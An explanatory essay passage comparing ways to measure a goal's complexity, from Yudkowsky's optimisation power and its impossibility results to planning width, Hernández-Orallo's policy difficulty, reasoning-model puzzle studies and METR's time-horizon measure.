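Utilities contain this information, but they have no fixed zero or unit. Like a temperature, which can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, a utility function describes the same preferences after we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. A score that changed when we did this would be measuring our choice of scale. The post therefore measures every utility from that of the worst outcome, w, and asks what share of the default expected utility above that level comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

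OPᵤ(x) = −log₂ ( Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)] over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)] over all y ).

The formula fails on the case that prompted it. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the best and second-best of three outcomes always make up the whole total. The second-best outcome therefore scores 0 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst.

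The post rightly objects that the formula is sensitive to an outcome that can't happen, since an impossible outcome shouldn't change the score at all. But it wrongly says that adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility makes the score arbitrarily low. Every real outcome is then almost equally far above the worst one, so the utilities stop mattering and the score returns to the one based on rankings. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, adding an impossible outcome at minus a million raises the score of the second-best outcome from 0 to 0.58 bits.

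The measure may not need utilities. In the discussion of the post, Altair argued that optimisation only means moving up an ordering, and that an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles. Suppose outcomes A to E run from worst to best. An agent has to know how much better E is than D to choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. A process that only moves up the ordering doesn't need this information. However, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that an ordering gives no way to average a system's performance over time. An assessor can use the system's worst or median moment instead, but has to decide which.

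The dispute hardly matters when the goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, because each outcome is either in the set or not, and a utility function has no degrees of preference to represent.

### An impossibility result

In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ask whether any measure based on utilities could do everything we want. Their score depends on the default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that results from the agent's action a, and the utility function u. They list seven requirements:

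1. Small changes in p, pₐ or u change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change it.
4. If the action leaves expected utility where it was, the score is zero.
5. A higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. If the agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the corresponding average of their scores.
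7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The last one is informal. A measure is weird if impossible outcomes can distort it, and uninteresting if it only gives the same information as expected utility.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that the first six requirements force the measure to be expected utility on a different scale. By requirement 6, the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes. Call the score of a single outcome s(x). By requirement 5, averages of s must rank all gambles exactly as averages of u do. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two functions which rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. So s is u on a new scale, and requirement 4 fixes the zero at the default's expected utility. One measure of this kind is

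(expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p) ÷ (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are any two fixed outcomes. This meets all six requirements, but it is just a rescaled gain in utility. The two authors leave open whether a cleverer choice of scale could still be interesting, and call their result "moderately strong evidence" that it couldn't.

Yudkowsky's measure meets requirements 2, 3 and 6 but fails 1, 4 and 5. It can give a higher average score to an action with lower expected utility. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the 3 has a higher expected utility than one that gives 0 or 4 with equal chances, which averages 2. But the guaranteed 3 scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79 bits.

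The proposed way out, suggested by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, gives up requirement 6. It starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes, whatever anyone wants. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high as the one it achieved. If it turned the world upside down for a gain that a slight nudge would have delivered, it gets credit only for the nudge. As the measure of disturbance, the post uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

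D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) ÷ p′(x)),

which is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes drawn from p in a code designed for p′. The score is the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ that do at least as well as pₐ, with a similar term for losses. It meets the first five requirements.

This version is a flawed measure of how demanding a goal is, because the score depends mostly on the agent's reliability and hardly at all on the size of the target. Suppose one target has a default chance of one in a thousand and another one in a million. An agent that hits either of them half the time scores about 1 bit, and an agent that always succeeds scores infinity on both. The divergence isn't symmetric, and D(p′‖p) works much better. Succeeding half the time then scores about 4 bits on the first target and 9 on the second, and certain success scores exactly −log₂ p(G), the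 goal's smallness.

A reader of *Optimisation Measures* questions requirements 4 and 5 with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and could earn more from a menial job than from a successful armed robbery. The reader asks why taking the job should count as the greater feat of optimisation. *Optimisation Measures* replies that we may want to credit only *useful* optimisation, which would exclude a difficult robbery that earns little. That is reasonable for a score for agents, but a measure of a goal's complexity doesn't need requirements 4 and 5, since a pointless goal can be very complex. The impossibility result therefore does little to weaken smallness as a criterion for goals.

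### Size without effort

A more serious objection is that smallness grows with the number of ways to fail, even when those ways are easy to avoid. Suppose a lamp has a dimmer with 1,024 settings instead of a switch with two. "Turn the lamp fully off" now scores 10 bits instead of 1, though turning a knob as far as it will go is no harder than flicking a switch. A critic commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* questioned the word "power" because the measure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space and ignores the number of trials. A better default helps with the dimmer, since people who turn a knob idly often turn it all the way, but it doesn't help in general.

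A goal with a smaller target can be easier to achieve, as a commenter named Toby showed with two goals in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). The first is to output 10 million bits that are all the same. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the goal scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output 10 million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This goal scores lower because many more outputs qualify, but it is much harder to achieve than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

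Yudkowsky replied that the first goal looks easy because a short program that solves it easily comes to mind. For a mind that could only try outputs at random and learn whether each one passed, identical bits would be the harder goal, and some other mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. To describe how easy a space is to search, we should ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it. Yudkowsky prefers to keep smallness as the basic quantity and build "impressiveness", which depends on how people think, on top of it.

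This is a good defence of smallness as a quantity, but it means accepting that smallness doesn't measure difficulty for any agent that does more than guess. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two tasks with the same chance of random success. The first is to find the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total. The second is to find values for the variables that make a logical formula true. If each task has one solution among 2⁴⁰ candidates, both score 40 bits. But the first takes only a subtraction, while no known method for the second stays efficient on every formula as formulas get longer.

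Armstrong, an AI researcher, also worried that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. One reply was that this is a feature of the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, then one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This reply seems right for a criterion of goal complexity, because "find the very best solution" can be a far more demanding goal than "find a good one", even if hardly anyone would care about the difference.

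A third complaint in the same discussion was that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, gets a perfect score under this measure. Armstrong replied that the score already reflects limits on time and memory, because it depends only on what the system achieves. For example, an AI that someone will smash in a year scores zero if its search is still running by then. The critic largely accepted this, and Armstrong granted that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm alone.

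But the score also counts things that we wouldn't call intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to achieve a lot in many areas with limited resources. "Efficient" has no exact definition here. Yudkowsky at first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, but later called this naive. A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion computing steps may be much better designed than one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, though the ratio is the same.

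### The five goals in bits

The first score in the table counts the listed outcomes equally. The last column replaces the equal count with another plausible default.

| Goal | Outcomes counted | Smallness | With another default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | On or off | 1 bit | 10 bits, if an untouched lamp comes on one time in a thousand |
| Win at Go | Win or loss | 1 bit | Hundreds of bits, if the player moves at random |
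| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | 3²⁰ legal positions | 31.7 bits | 0 bits, if the player moves at random for ever |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | 2⁴⁰ codes | 40 bits | Infinite, if nobody touches the lock |
| Type out a million random digits | 10¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ lists | 3.32 million bits | 144 bits, if a typist gets one digit in ten thousand wrong |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each of the 20 discs can be on any of three pegs, and the order of the discs on a peg is fixed, so there are 3²⁰ legal positions. Only one is the target, so the goal's complexity is 20 × log₂ 3, or about 31.7 bits. If the discs may end up on either of the other two pegs, the complexity is one bit lower. A player who makes random legal moves without a time limit will eventually reach the target, so compared with that default the goal isn't demanding at all.

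A goal's measured complexity depends on how we divide and weight the outcomes. In Go, if the only outcomes are a win and a loss, weighted equally, winning scores 1 bit, the same as switching on the lamp. If we split losses into losses on points, by resignation and on time, and still weight all outcomes equally, a win is one outcome in four and scores 2 bits, although the game hasn't changed.

Weighting matters far more. Suppose the default player picks legal moves at random against the professional. As a rough illustration, say a winning player makes 120 moves and one legal move in ten is good enough at each turn. The chance of playing well enough throughout is 10⁻¹²⁰, which gives about 400 bits. Under this default, the score now depends on the opponent's strength. Against a weaker player, more moves are good enough, and against another random player the score drops back to about 1 bit. If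 the default player is instead another professional of equal strength, winning again scores 1 bit.

The medical exam scores higher than the light switch by this criterion. On an exam with 200 questions, five options each and a pass mark of 120, guessing succeeds so rarely that passing scores more than 100 bits. But copying out the digits still scores far higher than all the other goals when we count outcomes equally. It scores lower than Go only if the default is someone who can already type.

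### Wentworth's equivalence

Smallness and description length are both measured in bits, which suggests that they might be two ways of measuring the same quantity. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length, which seems to support this.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. An efficient code for a probability distribution q gives an outcome x a codeword of about −log₂ q(x) bits, so likely outcomes get short codewords. Any utility function u can be turned into such a distribution:

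q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y) over all outcomes y.

Taking logarithms gives the length of the codeword for x:

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Averaging over the outcomes of an action gives

expected code length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

Z doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest expected description. Each extra unit of utility shortens the codeword by one bit. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, for example, Z is 7 and the codewords take about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits.

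*Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but points out that it doesn't give a useful measure in bits. The number of bits saved equals the number of units of utility gained, so doubling every utility doubles the bits without changing anyone's preferences.

The result also does not unite the two criteria. Wentworth's equivalence concerns the length of a description of the *outcome*, written in a code already built from the goal, whereas the description-length criterion measures how long a description the goal itself needs. The equivalence holds equally well for a utility function that fits on one line and for one that needs a table of a million entries.

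The two measures are connected, however, when the goal is a set of acceptable outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about the outcome needs log₂(number of possible outcomes) bits to record which one occurred, while someone who knows that the goal was met needs only log₂(number of acceptable outcomes) bits. The difference is exactly the goal's smallness. Smallness is therefore the number of bits we save in describing the result by knowing that the agent succeeded, whereas K(g) is roughly the number of bits needed to state the goal.

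Yudkowsky uses this kind of comparison to decide when it is worth regarding something as having a goal. If a coin lands 30 times in some random-looking sequence, we could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. This goal has a smallness of 30 bits, but it takes about 30 bits to state, so nothing is gained. If the sequence is instead ten million identical bits, a goal that takes a few hundred bits to state saves almost ten million bits. Even then, a goal may be unnecessary, because "it always comes up heads" predicts as much as "it wants to come up heads". Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness also weighs the complexity of a goal against how well an agent achieves it.

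For the list of random digits, knowing the goal saves 3.32 million bits, but stating it takes just as many, so the net saving is zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, each solved puzzle saves 31.7 bits, while describing a test for success takes about 2,000. We only have to state the goal once, though, so after about sixty solved puzzles the savings offset the length of the description.

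## Complexity as the steps and search needed to reach the goal

A goal can take no effort to reach even in a very intricate environment. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine an environment where every action earns full reward, although the relationships between the agent's actions and its observations are rich. The agent will probably never learn to predict its next observation, but it can do nothing and still get a perfect score. They suggest that people consider a problem difficult "if the simplest good solution to the problem is complex".

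On this view, a goal's complexity is the amount of work needed to achieve it. This work includes both finding a solution and carrying it out, and a goal that needs a lot of one may need hardly any of the other.

### The length of the shortest plan

The easiest thing to count is the number of actions in the shortest plan that achieves the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player who wants to move n discs has to move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest disc, then the smaller ones back on top of it. With M(n) for the number of moves,

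M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

which works out at 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, or about 12 days at one move a second. But there is nothing to work out along the way, because the description of the method is already a complete set of instructions, and a program for it fits in a few lines.

By contrast, opening the lock takes one entry, but an agent with no clue to the correct entry would need about 2³⁹ guesses (550 billion) on average if the lock allowed unlimited tries.

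The best argument for counting steps is that long plans leave more room for error. To finish the 20-disc puzzle without a slip 99 times out of 100, a player must average no more than about one slip in 100 million moves. Few people or machines are that reliable, however well they understand the puzzle. The count also doesn't depend on how anyone words the goal or which agent pursues it, though it depends on what counts as one step.

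Plan length gives strange results as a measure of complexity, though. Typing the million digits takes a million keystrokes, while a winner at Go makes perhaps 120 moves. Also, no single plan wins at Go, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies.

### Planning width

In automated planning, a problem's width is a measure of search that doesn't simply grow with the length of the plan. It applies to classical planning, where an agent knows the starting state and exactly what each action does. A state is a list of facts, such as "block A is clear" (nothing is on top of it). *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) defines width by how many facts the agent has to keep track of together on its way to the goal.

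*Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) compares planning width to a route of stepping stones. Each stone is a small set of facts to make true, and the first is true at the start. The agent must be able to turn any shortest plan for one stone into a shortest plan for the next by adding a single action. Any shortest plan for the last stone must also be a shortest plan for the goal. A route's size is the number of facts in its largest stone, and the width is the size of the smallest route.

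Their example has three blocks, with A on B, B on C and C on the table. The goal is to put C on A. The stones after the start are:

1. hold A
2. A is on the table
3. hold B
4. B is on the table
5. hold C, and A is clear
6. C is on A

The fifth stone needs both facts because an agent can get hold of C just as quickly by putting B on A, but then it can't put C on A with one more action. The largest stone has two facts, so the width is 2.

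The number of states a search may have to explore grows exponentially with width. If there are N possible facts, there are roughly Nᵏ sets of up to k facts. Lipovetzky and Geffner's search method explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any state that doesn't make some set of up to k facts true for the first time, so it explores at most about Nᵏ states. With 100 facts, that is 100 states for width 1, 10,000 for width 2 and a million for width 3. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) proves that the method always finds a shortest plan if the width is no more than k.

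To find out how wide ordinary planning problems are, Lipovetzky and Geffner took benchmark problems from 37 domains, including logistics, lifts and sliding-tile puzzles. They split these into 37,921 problems, each with a single goal fact, and recorded the smallest k at which their search solved each one. Averaged over the domains, k was 1 for 37.0% of the problems, 2 for 51.3% and higher for 11.7%. The true width can be larger than this k, because the search sometimes succeeds at a smaller k by finding a longer plan. With limits of two hours and two gigabytes of memory, their method solved 34,627 of the problems. Ordinary breadth-first search, which discards only repeated states, solved 8,762.

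Lipovetzky and Geffner infer that the hard part of these benchmarks is achieving several goals together. In the blocks domain, clearing one block has width 1 and putting one block on another has width 2, but Bonet and Geffner show that the width for arbitrary arrangements of blocks has no upper limit.

As a single goal, the list of random digits has a width of a million, because any smaller set of facts leaves out a digit that the agent could have typed wrongly. If the goal is split into one subgoal per digit, each subgoal needs a single keystroke, and Bonet and Geffner assign width 0 to anything that one action can achieve. So the width depends heavily on whether the goal comes with a good way to divide it up.

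Opening the lock can't be divided this way. Suppose the agent enters a code by setting 40 switches, all of them off at first, and then pulls a handle. If the right code has 20 switches on, the width is 20, because no smaller set of facts guarantees that all 20 are on. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 switches out of 40, and an agent that has 19 of them right can't tell that it is close.

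The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve. If the facts record which peg each disc is on, only 424,996 sets of up to four facts can ever be true, so a search with k = 4 explores at most that many states, too few to reach the goal. The width is therefore at least 5, and it grows as we add discs. But a player can solve the puzzle by moving the smallest disc one peg round on every odd move (the direction depends on the number of discs) and making the only legal move with another disc on every even move. By Bonet and Geffner's definitions, a rule like this splits a problem into subproblems of width 0. Width is a good measure of the search facing an agent that doesn't notice a pattern, but it overstates the difficulty for one that does.

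Width is also hard to calculate. Song and colleagues prove that deciding whether a problem's width is at most a given number is in general as hard as deciding whether the problem has a solution. An assessor can still get a lower limit on the width by running the search with k = 1, then 2, and so on. This method doesn't work for Go, because classical planning has no opponents.

### The simplest policy that works

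José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to measure the abilities of people, animals and machines, has a measure that comes very close to Legg and Hutter's remark about simple solutions. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the difficulty of a task is

difficulty = min { L(π) + log₂ S(π) } over all acceptable policies π,

where L(π) is the length of the policy in bits when written as a program, and S(π) is the number of computing steps it is expected to take. A policy is acceptable if its average score is at least 1 − ε, with 1 as a perfect score and ε as a tolerance that the assessor chooses.

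The sum comes from a search method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a task and tries programs, starting with the shortest. To reach a program of L bits, it must try about 2^L programs. If it runs each for S steps, the total is about 2^L × S steps, and the logarithm of this is L + log₂ S. The difficulty is therefore the logarithm of the work such an agent would need to find a good policy. Adding one bit to the program's length or doubling its running time doubles that work.

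Program length alone would be a poor measure, because the shortest program for a task may be very slow. The shortest Sudoku program, for example, would try every way of filling the grid. Adding running time to the measure favours a program that solves the puzzle efficiently, even if it is somewhat longer.

The tolerance matters because many tasks have no natural pass mark. Hernández-Orallo's example is a test from animal psychology in which the subject compares the number of dots on two panels. A program that samples 100 random points on each panel and compares how many are black scores 0.87 without counting the dots. With ten points it scores 0.75, and with one point 0.58. The task is easier than counting if 0.8 is good enough, as it is in many animal studies, but not if the assessor demands a perfect score.

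*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) points out that a sequence of actions can be highly complex even when the solution is intuitively easy. This is a reason to measure the complexity of the policy, although measuring that of the actions may seem more natural. For example, the keystrokes for typing out the random digits have a Kolmogorov complexity of 3.32 million bits, but the policy "type the next digit on the sheet" is very short.

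Defining a task's difficulty as the length of its shortest acceptable policy also ensures that no shorter policy can succeed at it, which the other criteria don't guarantee. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) warns that without such a link to policies, a very simple policy could score well on a task that counts as very difficult. This measure correctly assigns almost no difficulty to Legg and Hutter's intricate environment, because doing nothing is an acceptable policy there.

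The difficulty of a single problem is harder to measure than that of a general task. If a task consists only of 1252 ÷ 626, or only of 6 ÷ 3, the best policy is to print "2", so both tasks are equally trivial. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* therefore defines a problem's difficulty relative to a larger task, such as division in general. This is roughly the difficulty of the simplest policy that is efficient for the larger task and also solves the problem.

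The lock has the same complication. If we fix the code, the simplest policy is "enter this code", which takes a short program plus 40 bits for the code. No agent could know which program that is without being told. If tries are unlimited, "keep guessing" is also acceptable, and its 2³⁹ expected guesses add 39 bits to a program of similar length, so the two difficulties are nearly equal. If someone resets the lock to a random code before each single try, no policy is acceptable and the difficulty is infinite.

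The measure's main weakness is that it gives little weight to computing time. A run of 10²⁴ steps adds only 80 bits, the same as ten characters of code. A short program that learns Go by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, can therefore have a low score despite an enormous training run. This weighting suits an agent searching blindly through programs, since ten more characters multiply the number of candidates by 2⁸⁰. It is of little use to someone who already has the program and needs to know whether they have enough computing power to run it.

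### Why complexity classes can't score a single goal

Theoretical computer science measures difficulty by how the time or memory a problem requires grows with its size. But its complexity classes rank families of problems, so they don't measure how complex a single goal is.

One problem in Go, for example, is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on an n by n board. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that under Japanese rules this is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. As n grows, the time any method needs on the worst positions eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. But if the board is fixed at 19 by 19, there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, or about 10¹⁷², and a large enough table could list the answer to each. Looking up an answer would take a fixed amount of time, so this version belongs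 to the theory's easiest class, although no such table could exist in practice.

The classes also describe the worst cases. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Yet Lipovetzky and Geffner's simple search solved 91% of their benchmark problems.

What we know about hardness can also change. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the proof was machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Robson's result did not depend on the hypothesis.

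### Counting subgoals

Two studies from 2025 use simpler measures of work. *General agents contain world models* measures a goal by its depth, the number of subgoals an agent has to achieve in sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in N ordered steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair has depth N and the report has depth 1. The whole goal takes the larger depth, N.

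The paper's main theorem connects depth to knowledge. Suppose that on every goal up to depth n, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 at a depth of 51 and about 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent that can handle deeper goals must therefore have a more accurate model of the world, at least implicitly. For goals that concern only the next state, the agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

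A follow-up paper, *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a procedure in which the agent chooses between two goals. One is for an action to have a certain result exactly r times in n attempts, and the other is for it to have that result exactly r + 1 times. With nine attempts, an agent that prefers seven successes to six, but not eight to seven, is acting as if the probability of success were between 0.7 and 0.8. With more attempts, the range is narrower.

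*General agents contain world models* also tests the idea on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the models recovered from their choices fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

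Lu and colleagues show that this assumption is too demanding. If an agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, and the agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. They therefore require good performance only on goals that test one particular transition between states, and get a tighter error limit for that transition. With a depth of 50, a failure rate of 1% and P at one half, the error is at most about 0.013, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem.

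These results make depth useful for describing the range of goals an agent can handle, but depth is not a good measure of a single goal's complexity. The theorem assumes an agent that chooses well across a whole set of goals. A program that copies out a million digits achieves a million subgoals in order, but nobody could extract a model of the world from it. Depth also depends on how the goal is written. In the Tower of Hanoi, "Eventually have all 20 discs on the other peg" has a depth of 1, but listing every move as a subgoal gives a depth of over a million.

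### Puzzles of increasing size

The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), measures complexity by the size of a puzzle. Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and each model attempted each size 25 times.

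On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, though most were still well below their length limits. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

The most interesting result for measuring complexity is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better at the Tower of Hanoi than at River Crossing, even when River Crossing needed fewer moves. In River Crossing, actors, each with their own agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which takes 11. On larger versions, it made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about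 four in River Crossing.

Plan length would predict the opposite. River Crossing does offer more choices at each move, but Shojaee and colleagues note that the search for an 11-move crossing is still vastly smaller than the search for the 255-move solution to the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, where the models began to fail. They suspect that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, and say that their measure of complexity is mainly for comparing sizes of the same puzzle. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates a domain's own complexity from the part that depends on the agent, and familiarity with a puzzle belongs to the second part.

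Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, report that defenders of the models, led by Lawsen, blamed the study's design. One of their objections was that a model may have the right method and still fail because the solution is longer than the model can write. This is a fair point about the largest puzzles. If each move takes ten tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), a puzzle with 13 discs needs over 80,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But the objection doesn't apply to eight discs, which would need only about 2,500 tokens.

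Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection on Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four discs onwards, often moving discs back and forth in endless loops of legal moves.

They also point out a plain error in the River Crossing tests. The puzzle has no solution with more than five pairs and a boat for three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The version with three pairs is solvable, so the contrast with the Tower of Hanoi stands. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle was much easier, apparently because there are many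 ways to succeed with a boat for four and very few with a boat for three.

These models all date from 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the results are poor evidence of what AI can do today. They are still good evidence that neither the number of moves nor the size of a puzzle measures difficulty across different puzzles.

### The five goals by steps and by search

The table gives the length of the shortest successful plan, the number of possibilities that an agent without a method would face, and a rough estimate of difficulty as Hernández-Orallo defines it. As before, programs are written in a language like Python, and each character counts as eight bits. The agent can see the list of digits, and the lock's code is fixed.

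| Goal | Steps | Possibilities to search | Simplest policy, with running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 1 | 2 | 100 bits |
| Open the 40-bit lock in one try | 1 | 1.1 trillion codes | 140 bits |
| Type out a million random digits | 1,000,000 | None, since the list gives each digit | 200 bits |
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | 1,048,575 | 3.5 billion positions | 600 bits |
| Win at Go | About 120 | Up to 10¹⁷² positions | Tens of thousands of bits |

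The figure for Go assumes a program that contains the rules and a method of learning from its own games, and that has enough time to train before the match. The running time contributes little to any of the scores. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, it accounts for 20 of the 600 bits, and each extra disc adds one more bit.

All three measures rank the medical exam above the light switch, because the exam requires hundreds of answers, there are a great many ways to fill it in, and a policy that passes must contain a lot of medical knowledge. The measures rank almost everything else differently. Counting steps ranks Go far below copying. Counting possibilities ranks Go first. It also ranks the lock above the Tower of Hanoi, which seems right for an agent that has never seen the puzzle but wrong for one that knows the rule.

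The last column comes closest to the ordinary idea of a difficult goal, since Go scores highest and the copying task scores low. The gap between the lock, at 140 bits, and the lamp, at 100, is larger than it looks. The scores are logarithms, so finding the right policy by blind search takes about a trillion times as much work for the lock as for the lamp.

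## Complexity as difficulty for people

Program length and search describe how much work a goal would take an idealised agent. Many people who use or study AI would rather know how much work it would take a person, and OpenAI's definition of goal complexity also refers to how challenging a goal is for a human.

Difficulty for people is usually measured in working time. Hours are easy to understand, and they can measure both a software repair and a laboratory experiment. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. Hours also matter to users, who would have to pay for human work if the AI couldn't do the job. The measure doesn't depend on the AI being assessed, since people serve as the standard agent.

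### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on this idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate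 the length.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

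OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the curve implies an 80% chance of success on a 22-minute task and a 20% chance on one of about nine hours. These are the times people take. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since then. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. By early March 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours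 and doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. In May it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. For the longest tasks, METR mostly relies on someone's estimate of how long a person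 would take, because timing enough people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all their models and compared them with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success (R² ≈ 0.83). One possible reason, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

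Ord turns this into a simple model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with h as the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t ÷ h).

If the failure rate is constant, the model predicts an 80% horizon about a third (0.32) as long as the 50% horizon. In the fitted curves, it is between a quarter and a sixth as long, so the assumption of a constant rate is only roughly right.

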